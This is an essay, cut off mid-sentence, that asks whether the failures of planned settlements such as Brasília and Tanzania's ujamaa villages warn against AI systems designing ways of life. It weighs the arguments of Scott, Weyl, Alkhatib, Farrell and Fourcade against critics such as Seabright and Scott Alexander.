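# Do the failures of planned settlements warn against AI systems designing ways of life?

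## What the argument from planned settlements says

A planned settlement is a town or village where an authority designed the layout, and often the way of life, before the residents arrived. Governments built many of them in the twentieth century. Brazil built a new capital, Brasília, on an empty inland plateau. Tanzania and Ethiopia moved millions of farmers into villages that officials had laid out. Many of the planners wanted to make life better, but several of the best-known schemes failed the people who had to live in them.

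Those failures bear on a newer question: whether to let AI systems design ways of life. A way of life is the connected set of arrangements (housing, work, schooling, movement, association, custom) within which people live. An AI system could advise on one of these arrangements or, at the extreme, plan them all. The worry is that an AI planner might get this badly wrong for the same reasons that trained experts did, despite their good intentions and government backing. That depends on why the experts failed, and people who agree that the settlements failed can still disagree about why.

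### Scott's account of the failures

The argument usually starts from the work of James C. Scott (1936–2024), a political scientist and anthropologist at Yale. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), he tried to explain why so many well-meant schemes, from Soviet collective farms to new capitals in Brazil and India, ended badly.

Scott begins with legibility, meaning how far a government can see, count and compare the people it governs and what they do. He gives a small example in his later essay for Cato Unbound, *The Trouble with the View from Above*. People in Durham, Connecticut, call the road to Guilford the Guilford Road, while people in Guilford call the same road the Durham Road. Each name contains the fact most useful to locals, which is where the road goes. But an ambulance dispatcher can't tell which road "the Durham Road" is when several nearby towns have one, so the state calls this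 one Route 77. Scott doesn't object to such simplifications, because governments need them to relieve the poor and prevent disease as much as to tax and conscript.

The trouble starts when officials rebuild the world to fit their records of it. Foresters in eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony first learned to measure forests by the timber they would yield, then replaced mixed forest with straight rows of a single species, which were far easier to count and fell. Yields held up for nearly a century. Then the new forest used up the soil the old one had built, and growth fell steeply.

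Scott calls the confidence needed to rebuild a whole society this way high modernism, the belief that experts can redesign society from above on scientific principles. He distinguishes it from science because high modernists tended to judge a design by how it looked instead of testing it, as scientists do. If the houses stood in straight lines, they assumed the village would work.

They left out metis, a Greek word that Scott uses for practical knowledge that comes from long experience of a particular place or task and is hard to write down. When a large ship nears a major port, the captain usually hands over to a local pilot, who knows that harbour's currents, shifting sandbars and traffic. This knowledge isn't part of general seamanship, and most of it would be useless in the next port. Scott grants that guilds and elites often hoard metis, and that people gladly give up scrubbing clothes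 on a stone once they can afford a washing machine. But he claims that no formal scheme runs without some of it. Workers exploit this when they bring a factory almost to a halt by following every rule to the letter.

For a full-scale disaster Scott thinks four things must come together:

- an administrative ordering of nature and society, which makes people legible enough to rearrange;
- a high-modernist ideology, which makes rulers want to rearrange them;
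- an authoritarian state that is willing and able to use force;
- a civil society too weak to resist.

He says that "all four are necessary". He thinks high-modernist ideas could even lead to useful reform where planners had to negotiate with organised citizens.

These conditions explain how a bad plan comes to be imposed on millions of people, but not why the plan was bad. Scott treats that as a separate question, and his answer to it is mostly metis.

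### Brasília and the ujamaa villages

Brasília is the standard case of design by appearance. President Juscelino Kubitschek, who governed from 1956 to 1961, wanted a capital that would show Brazilians their future. The architects Lucio Costa and Oscar Niemeyer followed the doctrines of Le Corbusier, the Swiss-French modernist, and put housing, work, recreation and government in separate zones with fast roads between them. The state owned all the land, so they didn't have to bargain with anyone. Residents benefited from similar flats, plenty of green space, nearby schools and no traffic jams. But they had no street corners or sidewalk cafés, and the central square was so large that nobody would think of meeting a friend there. The first residents coined a word, *brasilite*, for the malaise of living there. Addresses made of acronyms suited the administrators but confused people trying to find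 their way around. The planners had expected the construction workers to leave, but the workers stayed, squatted, organised and won services and legal title. By 1980, Scott reports, 75% of the population lived in settlements that the plan had never anticipated, and the planned city held less than half the 557,000 people intended for it.

Moving to Tanzania's planned villages was voluntary at first. Julius Nyerere, the first president, wanted scattered farmers to gather in cooperative villages, which he called *ujamaa* (Swahili for "familyhood"), so that the state could bring them schools, clinics, clean water and tractors. In 1967 he insisted that no one could build socialist communities by compulsion. By 1970 just over half a million people, under 5% of the mainland population, had volunteered, according to figures from the scholar Mahmood Mamdani cited in African Arguments' *Tanzania* (2020).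 The government then turned to force, probably in 1973. Lal (2014), in *Self reliance and the state*, gives that year, *Ujamaa Policy* dates Nyerere's announcement of the change to 6 November 1973, and Scott dates the order to that December, though African Arguments gives 1972. Local coercion had started earlier. In 1970 Nyerere decided that everyone in Dodoma, a drought-prone region, should move into villages within fourteen months, and officials there let people know that only villagers would get famine relief. Between 1973 and 1976 soldiers and militia trucked families to the new sites, and officials burned many of the old houses to stop people going back. Scott puts the number moved at 5 million or more.

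### The argument in steps

Set out in full, the argument from these cases to AI is an argument by analogy:

1. Planned settlements such as Brasília and the ujamaa villages failed the people who lived in them.
2. They failed because their planners had some feature, F.
3. AI systems that designed ways of life would have F too.
4. So the ways of life that AI systems design will probably fail people in similar ways.

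As with any analogy, the argument can show only that its conclusion is likely, and each premise can be challenged. Scott's critics dispute how much the record shows, and the long-run results of the ujamaa villages are a separate question from how much misery the move caused. Paul Seabright challenged the second premise in his review of the book for the London Review of Books. He accepted that a taste for visual neatness had wrecked some of the schemes but denied that Scott's cases share a single cause. If Seabright is right, there may be no single F to carry over.

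The third premise is the only one about AI, and nobody can assess it until someone specifies F. F must be the same feature in both cases, and definite enough to look for in a machine. Le Corbusier may have been arrogant, for example, but it is unclear what the corresponding fact about a piece of software would be, and an argument that switches between the two proves nothing.

### Four candidates for what went wrong

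Scott's book contains material for at least four rival diagnoses of why the settlements failed. These are different from his four conditions, which concern when a plan turns into a catastrophe.

Perhaps the settlements failed because the planners did not know enough. Roughly 60% of the new Tanzanian villages stood on semi-arid land that could not support permanent cultivation. Officials moved farmers off flood land that their crops depended on, and housed them too far from their fields to guard the harvest against pests. In 1970 a member of parliament and five technical specialists paid one region a brief visit and designed a four-year plan for every ujamaa village there. By Mamdani's figures, Tanzania exported 540,000 tons of maize in 1970 and imported 300,000 tons in 1974, though 1974 was also a year of drought. Scott thinks that more time and skill would not have saved the scheme, because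 no government could have gathered and digested what the farmers knew. The economist J. Bradford DeLong (1999), in *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots*, pointed out that Friedrich Hayek had made much the same case against central planning decades before, arguing that the relevant knowledge exists only in scattered bits, in the heads of the people on the spot. If missing knowledge explains the failures, the question is whether AI can get that knowledge. A system that could talk at length with every household would learn far more than six visitors on a short trip, but it is much less clear whether it could learn what people cannot put into words.

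A planner who starts out ignorant can still do well by noticing and fixing mistakes, so the settlements may have failed because their planners did too little of this. Nyerere followed the campaign largely through totals. He told his party that 2,028,164 people lived in villages in 1973 and about 9.1 million in June 1975, and later gave a figure of 13 million in 7,684 villages. These totals showed little about how people were living. A few truckloads of angry people at a site that surveyors had staked out counted as one village. In some regions officials just relabelled existing settlements, so the totals are also a poor guide to how many people moved. Officials competed to report large numbers, which made it hard for bad news to reach the top, and the scheme was so big and moved so fast that many errors could no longer be fixed by the time they were discovered. Scott's own advice to planners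 fits this diagnosis best. He advises them to take small steps, prefer reversible changes, expect surprises, and leave room for residents to improve the design. An AI planner that checked its results every day and revised its plans accordingly might do much better than a ministry, provided that it was not tracking some new equivalent of the village count.

Another explanation is uniformity. The planners designed for an average person who needed a fixed amount of housing and water, and they gave everybody the same thing. An ujamaa village had to have at least 250 households, in houses of set dimensions, and each family got at most one or two acres, whatever its size. Scott, whom DeLong quotes, attributes this largely to the time and money officials must spend on every concession to variety, which push a planning office towards a single design. AI may soon remove that pressure, if a system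 can draft a separate plan for each household at almost no expense. A different pressure towards sameness could replace it if one system, with one set of tendencies, ends up designing for everyone.

The remaining diagnosis is that residents lacked power: they could not refuse the plan, change it or leave. The most telling case is the Ruvuma Development Association, a group of fifteen communal villages in southern Tanzania that young party activists had started for themselves from 1960 on. Each village devised its own form of cooperation, and Nyerere held one of them up as a model. Then officials ordered every family to grow an acre of tobacco, and the villagers protested because they expected hard work for no profit. In 1968 the government banned the association and seized its assets. Scott cautions that outside money makes it hard to tell how sound the villages were as businesses. Still,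 the villagers had local knowledge, could correct their own mistakes and were not living to a standard plan, and none of this protected them. The squatters of Brasília did better, and Scott attributes much of their success to Brazilian politicians needing their votes. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2017) goes further, treating high-modernist talk of progress as cover for schemes that served the state's wish for control, often quite successfully. If this diagnosis is right, who commands the AI and whether residents can say no matter far more than how clever it is.

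We can reach opposite verdicts on the same system depending on which of these diagnoses we accept. Suppose an AI planner knows each household's routines in detail, fits its plan to each household, updates the plan weekly, and answers to a ministry that residents cannot vote out. This is a large improvement on Tanzania in 1974 in knowledge, correction and uniformity, but residents may well have less power, since a government that knows everyone's routines can also find and punish the people who depart from them.

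The warning is strong if any one of the four faults can ruin a settlement, because an AI planner would then have to avoid them all. If it takes several at once, correcting one or two might prevent the worst harm. The Tanzanian campaign doesn't show which is true, because it had all four. Brasília is slightly more informative. Its planners were about as ignorant of residents' habits as Nyerere's officials were, and at least as fond of uniformity, but many of the people affected had some political leverage. The result was dreariness and sprawl, rather than the burned houses and failed harvests of Tanzania. This fits the view that ignorance and uniformity make a plan bad, while residents' powerlessness determines how much harm it does. But the two cases differ in so many other ways that they support this view only weakly.

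### How much of life the AI designs

"AI designing a way of life" covers a wide range of things, and the argument need not apply equally to all of them. It helps to think of a scale with five steps:

1. Advice to a person. A chatbot suggests which of two towns a nurse should move to.
2. Defaults on a platform. A housing app's AI decides which flats, in which neighbourhoods, each user sees first.
3. The plan of a district. An AI system draws the streets, homes, shops and schools for several thousand people, and a city council votes on the drawing.
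4. The running of a town's institutions. An AI system assigns school places, sets bus routes and work shifts, and alters the rules as it goes.
5. The arrangement of a whole society. A very capable system settles where millions of people live, what work they do, how their children learn and which customs it encourages.

More of life comes under the design at each step up. Declining it usually gets harder too, and so does undoing it.

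The nurse can ignore the chatbot, so the diagnosis of powerlessness hardly applies to the first step. The diagnosis of uniformity might still apply if very many people ask the same system the same question and get the same answer. The platform is a private business, but Scott did not limit his argument to governments. In the Cato Unbound essay he wrote that his conclusions apply equally to standardisation by markets, where simplification has to be profitable. The district plan is the closest match to Brasília, though a council can reject it, which is a large difference.

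The historical cases offer the least guidance about AI systems capable enough to arrange a whole society, and they may make such systems look safer than they are. Scott describes Tanzania's government as relatively weak. Farmers ran away from the new villages, smuggled their crops, traded unofficially and worked slowly on the communal fields, and he thinks this resistance made the scheme much less destructive in practice than it was on paper. A highly capable AI system might leave people far fewer ways to resist.

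## The case that the warning applies to AI

Scott wrote about officials with maps and ledgers, and others have applied his argument to computers. The simplest version is that computing repeats what the officials did. Raghavan and Schneier (2024), in *Seeing Like a Data Structure*, argue that software relies on the kind of abstraction Scott documented, but applies it faster and almost everywhere. KWI Blog's *Rule by Algorithm* (2025) similarly argues that states have always used record-keeping technology to simplify and control society, so AI in the civil service will probably bring problems of its own.

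That is likely true, but the resemblance is too general to show much. Hospitals and bus companies also work from simplified descriptions of the world, and most of them do all right. The analogy needs a specific fault that planners and AI systems share.

### Weyl's argument about experts

In *Why I Am Not A Technocrat*, the economist Glen Weyl (2019) defines technocracy as the view that experts trained in formal methods should settle most policy questions, while the public judges only the final outcomes. He describes himself as an internal critic of these experts.

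Weyl argues that formal systems, such as economic models and census categories, are useful because they simplify. He borrows Jorge Luis Borges's point that a fully accurate map would have to be as large as the country. So every such system omits something, and its designers can't list the omissions in advance.

The omissions also follow a pattern, because designers are a small part of society with similar training and similar friends. They tend to miss gaps that don't hurt people like them, and they treat their shared assumptions as purely technical. Weyl adds that even a well-meaning closed circle of experts will start to defend its own interests in technical language.

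Outsiders could in principle point out what is missing, but the designers accept their input only in forms the designers chose, such as votes, "likes", bets, survey answers and purchases. Weyl's best evidence that these forms lose something is that experts argue with one another in papers, seminars and long conversations, and would never settle a technical dispute by counting likes. If the public can't join those conversations and may judge only outcomes, mistakes come to light only after they have caused a disaster.

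Weyl grants that each generation of experts corrects the mistakes of the last. Urban planners now study Jane Jacobs, the journalist who described the street life that modernist planners were destroying. But he thinks the underlying habit persists, and he cites eastern Europe after communism. The advocates of rapid privatisation had learned to distrust planners and expected free markets to avoid the planners' errors. Yet somebody still had to choose the methods of privatisation, the auctions and the regulations. Weyl says that a tiny group of technocrats from Harvard made most of those choices, with minimal input from Poles and Russians, and that a small number of oligarchs made enormous profits. If he is right, the fact that AI designers have read Scott shouldn't reassure us much.

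The history supports Weyl less well than he suggests. He mentions technocracy's successes only as exceptions, and the blogger Scott Alexander objected to roughly this in a reply. His gravest case also fits his argument badly. Weyl treats the Holodomor, the famine that killed millions in Soviet Ukraine in the early 1930s, as a failure of communication, though historians still dispute how far Stalin intended the deaths. Stalin's circle had decided that Ukrainian nationalists were distorting the reports of shortage, and it often punished people who passed on warnings, which discouraged further warnings. The problem was therefore that the people giving warnings had no protection, rather than that the warnings came in the wrong form, and a better channel for complaints would have done little for them.

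Weyl applies this argument to AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals people want them to. He describes AI systems, including "good" ones, as formal systems that a narrow group builds around its own idea of the good. If that group's formal language can never express some essential information, the group can't solve alignment on the terms it has set.

This was a reasonable description of much alignment research in 2019, when the standard worry was a machine with a badly specified goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible. It fits language models less well, because their developers train them on an enormous body of ordinary writing and then adjust how they behave, rather than writing the good down as a formula. A resident could complain to such a system in her own words and at any length, the kind of input Weyl says technocrats shut out. Weyl left some room for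 this. He called the failing unavoidable at least until someone finds formal systems far better at capturing the richness of human problems, and "probably for all time".

Weyl gives good reason to expect that an AI planner will leave things out, but much weaker reason to think residents will be unable to report what is missing. However, developers choose which answers the training rewards, and a system need not act on the complaints it receives.

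Weyl does offer some evidence about machine learning itself. Companies and governments use adaptive systems to optimise quantities they can measure, and they usually test these systems in short, controlled experiments. The measures therefore have to show results quickly, and the experiments can miss wider effects on society that people on the ground soon notice. Weyl blames Facebook's pursuit of engagement for inciting genocide in Myanmar. Here the fault is in a working algorithmic system, whereas elsewhere he infers it from human planners. But Facebook chose the target and was slow to hear about its effects, so the case is evidence about the company as much as about algorithms.

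### How an omission turns into harm

In *To Live in Their Utopia* (2021), Ali Alkhatib, then a fellow at the Center for Applied Data Ethics in San Francisco, tried to explain how omissions lead to damage. According to VentureBeat's *Center for Applied Data Ethics suggests treating AI like a bureaucracy* (2021), he builds on Scott's example of foresters, whose abridged maps recorded the timber and left out the rest of the forest. An abridged map does no harm by itself, but when powerful people use it as a guide for changing the land, they tend to destroy whatever it leaves out. A reader's notes on the paper, *To Live in their Utopia*, give Alkhatib's phrase for such omissions, "targets of erasure".

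The utopia of the title is the simplified world that an AI system forms in training, where everything in the data is explained by other things in the data. Real people then have to live by its terms. In *Utopia and loose threads*, a blog post about the paper, Alkhatib gives the example of someone who has $8 to their name while their neighbours have $250,000. A model trained on data that contain nothing about slavery or white supremacy can still find a pattern, because the ZIP code (the American postal code) or some other recorded fact will account for part of the gap. But it can't give the direct explanation, that this person's ancestors were slaves, because nothing in the data represents it.

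Alkhatib's example ends with the wrong explanation, but it is easy to extend to the harm that could follow. Suppose a town uses this model to run its housing programme. If poverty is correlated with ZIP code, the obvious remedy is to move poor households to a better one. So the town breaks up a neighbourhood where people lend each other money and mind each other's children, none of which is in the data either, and the families may well be as poor at their new addresses as before. The town's form gives a mother no way to object that her address was never the problem. If her household stays poor, the next year's data will record a poor household in a good neighbourhood, and the model can attribute this only to something about the household.

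The comparison with bureaucracy is apt because a human official with a census could make every one of these mistakes. The example depends on a narrow kind of model, though. Any current language model can describe how slavery and later discrimination produced the racial wealth gap, because its training text includes a great deal of history. Alkhatib's doubt that a computational model can accommodate the historical explanation at all is therefore too strong. The objection still holds in part, because a system can produce the right explanation on request while the town's allocation score is still based on ZIP codes.

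### Finer categories and hidden ones

Other critics who draw on Scott, including the political scientist Henry Farrell and the sociologist Marion Fourcade, accept that machine learning leaves out much less than a ministry does. In *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism* (2023), Farrell and Fourcade use "high-tech modernism" to mean the application of machine-learning algorithms to social, economic and political life. They think it has the same root as Scott's high modernism, because both work by classification. Bureaucracies and algorithms both make people legible by sorting them into categories and treating them accordingly.

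The categories are very different, however. An official in Tanzania worked with households and acres. Netflix sorts its viewers into more than two thousand "microcommunities", and each film that someone watches shifts their place in the scheme and might create a new category. In this respect, the scheme resembles a market as much as a bureaucracy. Farrell and Fourcade conclude that algorithms push people to compete, whereas bureaucracy pushed them towards sameness. They thereby come close to abandoning the claim that uniformity is the problem, at least where plans can differ from one household to the next.

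They concede less of the argument that planners fail because they lack knowledge. Farrell has since come to treat AI as a social technology like markets and bureaucracies, which all cope with a complicated society by compressing information about it. A price leaves out most of what went into making a loaf of bread, and a trained model leaves out most of the detail in its training data. Developers train a model to do well on average, which usually makes it worse on rare cases, often with no sign that a case is rare. An AI planner might therefore suit most families but badly misjudge one with an unusual need.

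This argument comes closer than anything in Weyl or Alkhatib to showing that AI shares the planners' ignorance, because it rests on how developers build the systems. It doesn't show that the ignorance is equally bad, since human officials also compress information, usually more crudely. Farrell expects AI to ease some problems, worsen others and create new ones, a much weaker claim than predicting another Brasília. In *High Modernism made our world*, an essay written just after Scott's death, Farrell (2024) compared Brasília with Facebook's failed ambition to connect the world, but he called it an open question whether language models can capture tacit knowledge, which is what people know how to do but can't fully state.

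Farrell and Fourcade worry most that machine learning may make it harder for people to correct how they are classified. They draw on the philosopher Ian Hacking, who observed that people react to the categories institutions put them in. People may grow into a label, dispute it, or organise against it, and officials may then change the category. People can react in these ways only if they know the category exists. A machine-learning system can assign someone to a group that has no name, record how they respond, and reassign them, and even its engineers may struggle to say what the group's members have in common.

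Farrell and Fourcade's example is American credit. Until the 1970s lenders routinely used race, sex and marital status to decide who could borrow. They also "redlined" poor and mostly Black neighbourhoods, treating whole districts as bad risks, which anyone could see on a map. After the law forbade this discrimination, lenders turned to scoring each individual's risk. Machine learning later added much weaker signals, such as the average battery level of an applicant's phone. Farrell and Fourcade argue that racial disparities persisted through these changes but became harder to see, and that borrowers found it harder to act together against a score than against a line on a map.

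The same thing could happen in a town. Suppose the old plan gives no bus to anyone living east of the railway. The people there can see this on a map, realise that their neighbours share the grievance, and march on the town hall. Now suppose an AI planner gives every household its own timetable, and people east of the railway wait ten minutes longer on average. The difference isn't written in any published rule, and each family thinks it has been unlucky.

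A system that updates itself constantly can still fail to correct its mistakes, because it corrects only for missing its target, and its owner sets the target. Social media companies, for example, aim at engagement because people who keep scrolling see more advertisements. If the town has told its planner to minimise the total cost of the buses, the extra ten minutes east of the railway doesn't count as a mistake.

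So the difference between algorithms and bureaucracies changes the form of the harm, and I expect it often reduces the harm.

A longer wait for the bus is much less serious than a burned house. Farrell and Fourcade show that people lose a means of protest, but not that they end up worse off than under the old categories. Visibility didn't do enough to help the victims of redlining, since lenders continued the practice for decades. Farrell and Fourcade concede that democratic governments often ignored inconvenient complaints, especially from marginalised groups. An auditor with the town's records could find the ten-minute gap in an afternoon, provided whoever runs the system allowed it.

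### Why accept the planner at all?

That proviso concerns power, and Alkhatib thinks power explains most of the rest. In a later essay, *AI Kremlinology*, he writes that algorithmic harm is possible because the system captures people, often against their will, and faces no consequences when it makes a wrong decision. The reader's notes on his paper explain the reasoning. A bureaucracy that people can leave has to keep track of their needs or lose them, but one they can't leave can become more and more detached from their lives, even if its designers carefully removed the bias from the data beforehand. On this view, ignorance is partly a result of power, because planners don't need to know much about people who can't leave.

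This is a plausible account of Tanzania, but Alkhatib's two conditions concern the institution around a system, not AI itself. Someone who dislikes a film recommendation can ignore it, while a defendant can't choose a different bail algorithm. He mentions Black defendants denied bail and disabled applicants rejected for jobs, and says these are old forms of harm. He also has little faith in detailed studies of particular systems, because a company can change its model within hours and make the findings irrelevant. He compares such work to Kremlinology, the practice of guessing at Soviet politics from scraps of evidence. His argument therefore rests on the two conditions, which we would have to check for in each case. VentureBeat reports that his paper recommends asking whether an AI system shifts power, instead of whether it meets a numerical definition of fairness, and that it defends people's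 refusal to take part.

Weyl compares AI alignment to a "genius dictator alignment problem", the problem of making sure that a brilliant dictator serves the public. He says most supporters of democracy would reject this problem because it assumes that we must have the dictator. They would judge how friendly a dictator was mainly by how much power she gave away. Weyl would therefore put less effort into giving a powerful AI the right goals and more into institutions that stop any small group, human or artificial, from holding vastly disproportionate power. He also wants AI to be legible to residents, meaning that they can understand its aims and faults well enough to criticise it, though he admits that this can conflict with making a design true to a complicated world. His argument doesn't assume that machines are inferior to people, since he wouldn't want any one family to rule the world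 either.

I think this is the hardest part of the case to answer, because better technology doesn't touch it.

Residents can still ask why they should accept an AI planner's rule, however well it knows and serves them. But this argument no longer depends on the settlements having failed. Their failures illustrate Weyl's principle but aren't the main evidence for it. He could still have objected to the way planners imposed Brasília even if the city had delighted everyone who moved there.

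The argument also applies only where an AI system would rule. A city council that votes on a district plan drawn by an AI has not accepted a dictator. Alignment researchers can also reply that someone may build very powerful systems whatever supporters of democracy prefer, and then it matters a great deal what those systems aim at. Weyl's wording allows for this, since he says only that alignment shouldn't be the exclusive or even the primary goal.

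People might also hand over power gradually, without anyone seizing it. Cosmos Institute's *Autonomy or Empire* approaches this through Lewis Mumford, an American historian of cities and technology. The 1939 New York World's Fair exhibited Democracity, a model metropolis with uniform housing, strict zoning and a central hub. Mumford complained in the *New Yorker* that exhibits of this kind ignored how people actually work and play. Living in Democracity would have meant accepting someone else's decisions about where you lived, where you worked and how you moved about.

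Mumford called technologies authoritarian if they concentrated power in large organisations and enforced uniform routines, and democratic if they were small and adaptable enough for people to use on their own terms. Cosmos Institute argues that most inventions can become either, giving railways as an example. The Russian state ran its lines out from St Petersburg and Moscow to move troops and control the provinces. American railways produced huge companies that dictated freight rates, but they also let farmers reach new markets and migrants move inland.

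AI has both tendencies too, according to Cosmos Institute. Only a few companies and states can afford the computing clusters that train the most capable models, but universities and hobbyists can adapt an existing model cheaply. The institute also worries about deference. Some employers let software decide which applicants to interview, and a joke spread online about "Claude Boys", who would do whatever a chatbot advised. Deference matters even for the nurse who asks a chatbot where to move, because her freedom to ignore the answer is worth less if she has lost the habit of deciding such things for herself.

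A meme and a few habits are weak evidence that this is happening widely. Democracity isn't evidence of failure, because nobody ever lived there. And if AI can turn out authoritarian or not, as the railways did, then the authoritarian fault isn't built into it, and the warning applies only to some ways of building and governing it.

The worry has continued into 2026 in much the same terms. Hendrix (2026), in *How to Become an Algorithmic Problem*, introduces a podcast about the political scientist José Marichal by asking what people lose when automated systems optimise human behaviour at scale. Marichal, in *You Must Become an Algorithmic Problem*, suggests that if algorithms can't fully predict us, we may learn to classify ourselves in the way the model requires. The critic Rob Horning, in *The slovenly wilderness*, is a little more hopeful. He accuses AI companies of trying to eliminate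 local knowledge, but expects new local knowledge to grow up around their systems as people work out how to get by under them. He thinks vulnerable people will suffer most in the meantime.

*Utopia and loose threads* describes a case that fits both predictions. Young rappers in Chicago studied YouTube's analytics and worked out what got their videos promoted, such as naming other rappers, collaborating, and posting at certain times. This was a kind of metis. Unlike Tanzanian farmers, who resisted the official plan, the rappers succeeded by giving the system more of what it rewarded.

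## The case that the settlement record proves less than is claimed

Critics of AI planning mostly assume that planned settlements failed, and that they failed because experts planned them. Some of Scott's readers accept neither point. They argue that his book mixes a good argument with a bad one, or that the debate rests on a handful of cases that people cite because they went so badly. Economists have also re-examined Tanzania using satellite images and survey data, and found that some of the places planners laid out there have done well.

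### Two theses in one book

Paul Seabright's review of Scott in the London Review of Books begins with Aimé and Véronique Guibert, a wealthy couple who had never made wine when they bought land in the Languedoc in southern France in the early 1970s. They consulted two professors, one an expert on wine and the other on the geology of vineyards, and followed their advice. A French guide compared their 1978 vintage to Château Lafite. In one of Scott's stories, the vines would have died for want of something that every local grower knew. Seabright says nobody expects the story to end well when he starts telling it. He thinks people are biased against stories in which book learning succeeds, though they forget the bias when their children fall ill or they board a plane.

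Seabright suspects Scott of the same bias, and he finds two theses in the book. One, which he finds convincing, is that certain schemes failed because their planners were fixated on visual simplicity. In Ethiopia under the Mengistu dictatorship, for example, one farmer had to move his large, well-built house about twenty feet to line it up with the others in its row.

The more ambitious thesis is that all systematic plans based on simplifying and generalising are bound to fail. Seabright points out that "fail" is ambiguous. If it means delivering less than a plan's keenest supporters hoped, the thesis is a truism, because nearly every plan does that. The thesis is interesting only if it means that people would have been better off without such plans, and Scott's own cases count against that claim. Scott groups scientific agriculture with Soviet collectivisation. Seabright accepts that scientific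 agriculture has caused serious environmental problems, but he thinks its achievements against poverty are far larger. In medicine, Scott praises remedies that predate modern science, such as variolation, an early form of inoculation against smallpox. But folk practice also included cutting umbilical cords with dirty sickles, and Seabright credits the dramatic fall in infant mortality almost entirely to the modern hygiene and public health that replaced such customs.

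Agriculture is probably the strongest of these counterexamples. Synthetic fertiliser, high-yield crops and machinery help to feed most of the eight billion people now alive. The Green Revolution, which spread high-yield wheat and rice through much of Asia and Latin America in the second half of the twentieth century, relied on standard varieties across whole continents. But unlike in collectivisation, breeders tried new varieties in test plots and dropped the ones that did badly, and many farmers could decide whether to plant the seed. The case therefore shows that generic expert knowledge can do enormous good, but it gives much less support to planners who skip the trials and use soldiers to impose their plans.

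The second thesis that Seabright attributes to Scott is also partly Seabright's own reconstruction. He admits that Scott hints at it but never quite asserts it. Scott's four conditions for catastrophe even imply that most plans will not end in one. The criticism therefore applies more to people who borrow from the book than to the book itself. Anyone who argues that planners simplify, that AI simplifies, and that AI planning will therefore fail is relying on the second thesis. The first thesis is sounder but harder to apply to AI, because software has no obvious bias toward straight streets. It might favour designs that score well on whatever its owners measure, which would be a similar fault, but we would need to study AI systems, rather than cities like Brasília, to know that.

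### The same few failures

In *Contra Weyl On Technocracy* (2021), Scott Alexander worried that everyone who writes about top-down planning analyses the same three failures: Soviet collective farms, Brasília, and the work of Robert Moses, the official who drove highways through New York. So he described other schemes in the same scornful terms. In this telling, experts with mathematical models forced vaccines on a hostile public, despite rallies against smallpox vaccination that drew tens of thousands of people in nineteenth-century England. Nine unelected judges with elite degrees upended the school systems of thousands of communities to end racial segregation. Federal bureaucrats laid a grid of numbered highways across the United States and crushed local revolts where they could. He also included coronavirus lockdowns and climate change, where he thinks the United States went wrong by leaving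 the decision to ordinary politics instead of to the experts.

If all this counts as technocracy, technocracy has had some large successes. Alexander suggests that Scott's cases might be famous because such failures are unusual.

Alexander also doubts that the standard cases are examples of expert rule. Moses had no training in planning. Niemeyer never tested his ideas by building a modernist village and a control village, comparing how they did, and scaling up the more successful one. Alexander grants that such a test might have misled Niemeyer, perhaps because he measured the wrong things. But he objects to using the failure of an untested design as an argument against people who want to test designs.

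Alexander argues that formal rules limit the bias of whoever applies them. An admissions officer who dislikes Asian applicants can reject them one at a time without anybody noticing, but anyone in the country can inspect a change to the weights in a published formula, and such a change can't be aimed nearly as precisely. He also describes research in which a statistical rule for diagnosing psychosis did better than doctors. Doctors who used the rule to supplement their own judgment usually still did worse than the rule alone. He is unsure whether this carries over to social policy. If it does, adding local judgment to an AI system's plan would sometimes make the plan worse.

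In *Weyl Contra Me On Technocracy*, Weyl conceded that he had misjudged some of the people he was criticising but denied relying on overused examples. He said his essay had included contemporary cases, and that he had recently been blowing the whistle on one in which economists helped design a mass privatisation of public resources. He also disputed two of Alexander's counterexamples. Technocrats did not invent desegregation, he argued, since communities had campaigned for it for decades. Taiwan, which Weyl considered the best performer against the coronavirus, had relied partly on its digital minister, Audrey Tang, who had deliberately turned away from the outlook he was criticising. Weyl added that he designs formal mechanisms for a living, but opposes adopting them without justifying them to people who reason differently. He thinks experts often call their own way of reasoning a "mechanism"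 to present it as uniquely unbiased.

Weyl has the stronger argument about desegregation. The highways are a doubtful success too, since they destroyed many city neighbourhoods. But he has no answer to vaccination, the best example on the list. Vaccination is still very different from planning Brasília, because a vaccine changes one thing about a person's life and anyone can count the deaths before and after. People disagree about what to count when judging a new town, which changes dozens of things at once.

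Weyl's newer cases also only add more failures to the list, so they don't answer Alexander's main objection, which is about how critics of planning choose their examples. To know how often planning fails, we would need to know the total number of schemes, which neither Weyl nor Alexander has.

### How a list of failures misleads

An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that governments planned 1,000 settlements and 100 failed. Disasters attract historians, so suppose also that 80% of the failures have a book about them but only 5% of the successes do. There would then be 80 books about failures and 45 about successes. Someone who read all 125 would find that 64% of the settlements they read about had failed, when the true figure was 10%.

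In this example, a failed settlement is sixteen times as likely as a successful one to have a book written about it. Even if every book is accurate, the odds of failure among settlements with books are 16 to 9, while the real odds are 1 to 9.

Studying only failures can also lead people to the wrong cause. Suppose that the planners of 900 of the 1,000 settlements never consulted the residents, and that these include 90 of the 100 failures. Someone who studied only the failures would see that planners hadn't consulted residents in 90% of them, and might blame the lack of consultation. But the failure rate was 10% both without consultation (90 of 900) and with it (10 of 100). All four diagnoses have this problem, because missing knowledge, missing correction, uniformity and powerlessness might each be present in most of the famous disasters and also in hundreds of adequate towns that nobody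 has written about.

Nobody knows how often successful and failed settlements are recorded, and some biases hide failures. Governments publicise their model villages, and settlements that people quietly abandoned may leave few records. Even a low failure rate is not very reassuring if the failures include famines. A single AI system that designed a thousand towns could also make the same mistake in all of them, whereas separate planning offices make mostly different mistakes, so the average failure rate of human planning would be a poor guide to the worst outcome.

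Comparing planned places with similar unplanned ones avoids the selection problem. Economists have done this in Tanzania for two schemes of the same era.

### Serviced plots in Tanzanian cities

While Nyerere's officials were moving farmers into villages, his government was running a much less famous programme with the World Bank, called Sites and Services. From the 1970s into the 1980s, planners laid out twelve new neighbourhoods on mostly empty land at the edges of seven cities. They marked out formal plots, built mostly unpaved roads, laid water mains, and added a few schools, clinics and markets. People paid a fee for a plot and built their own houses.

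Michaels, Nigmatulina and colleagues (2021), in *Planning ahead for better neighborhoods*, studied what had become of these places by the 2010s. They divided the land into blocks of 50 by 50 metres and compared blocks inside the planned areas with blocks up to 500 metres outside, using only land that was empty before the programme began. Economists call this a spatial regression discontinuity design. Plots just inside and just outside the line have much the same soil and the same distance to jobs, so if the housing changes abruptly at the line, the plan is the likely reason. In simplified form, the equation is

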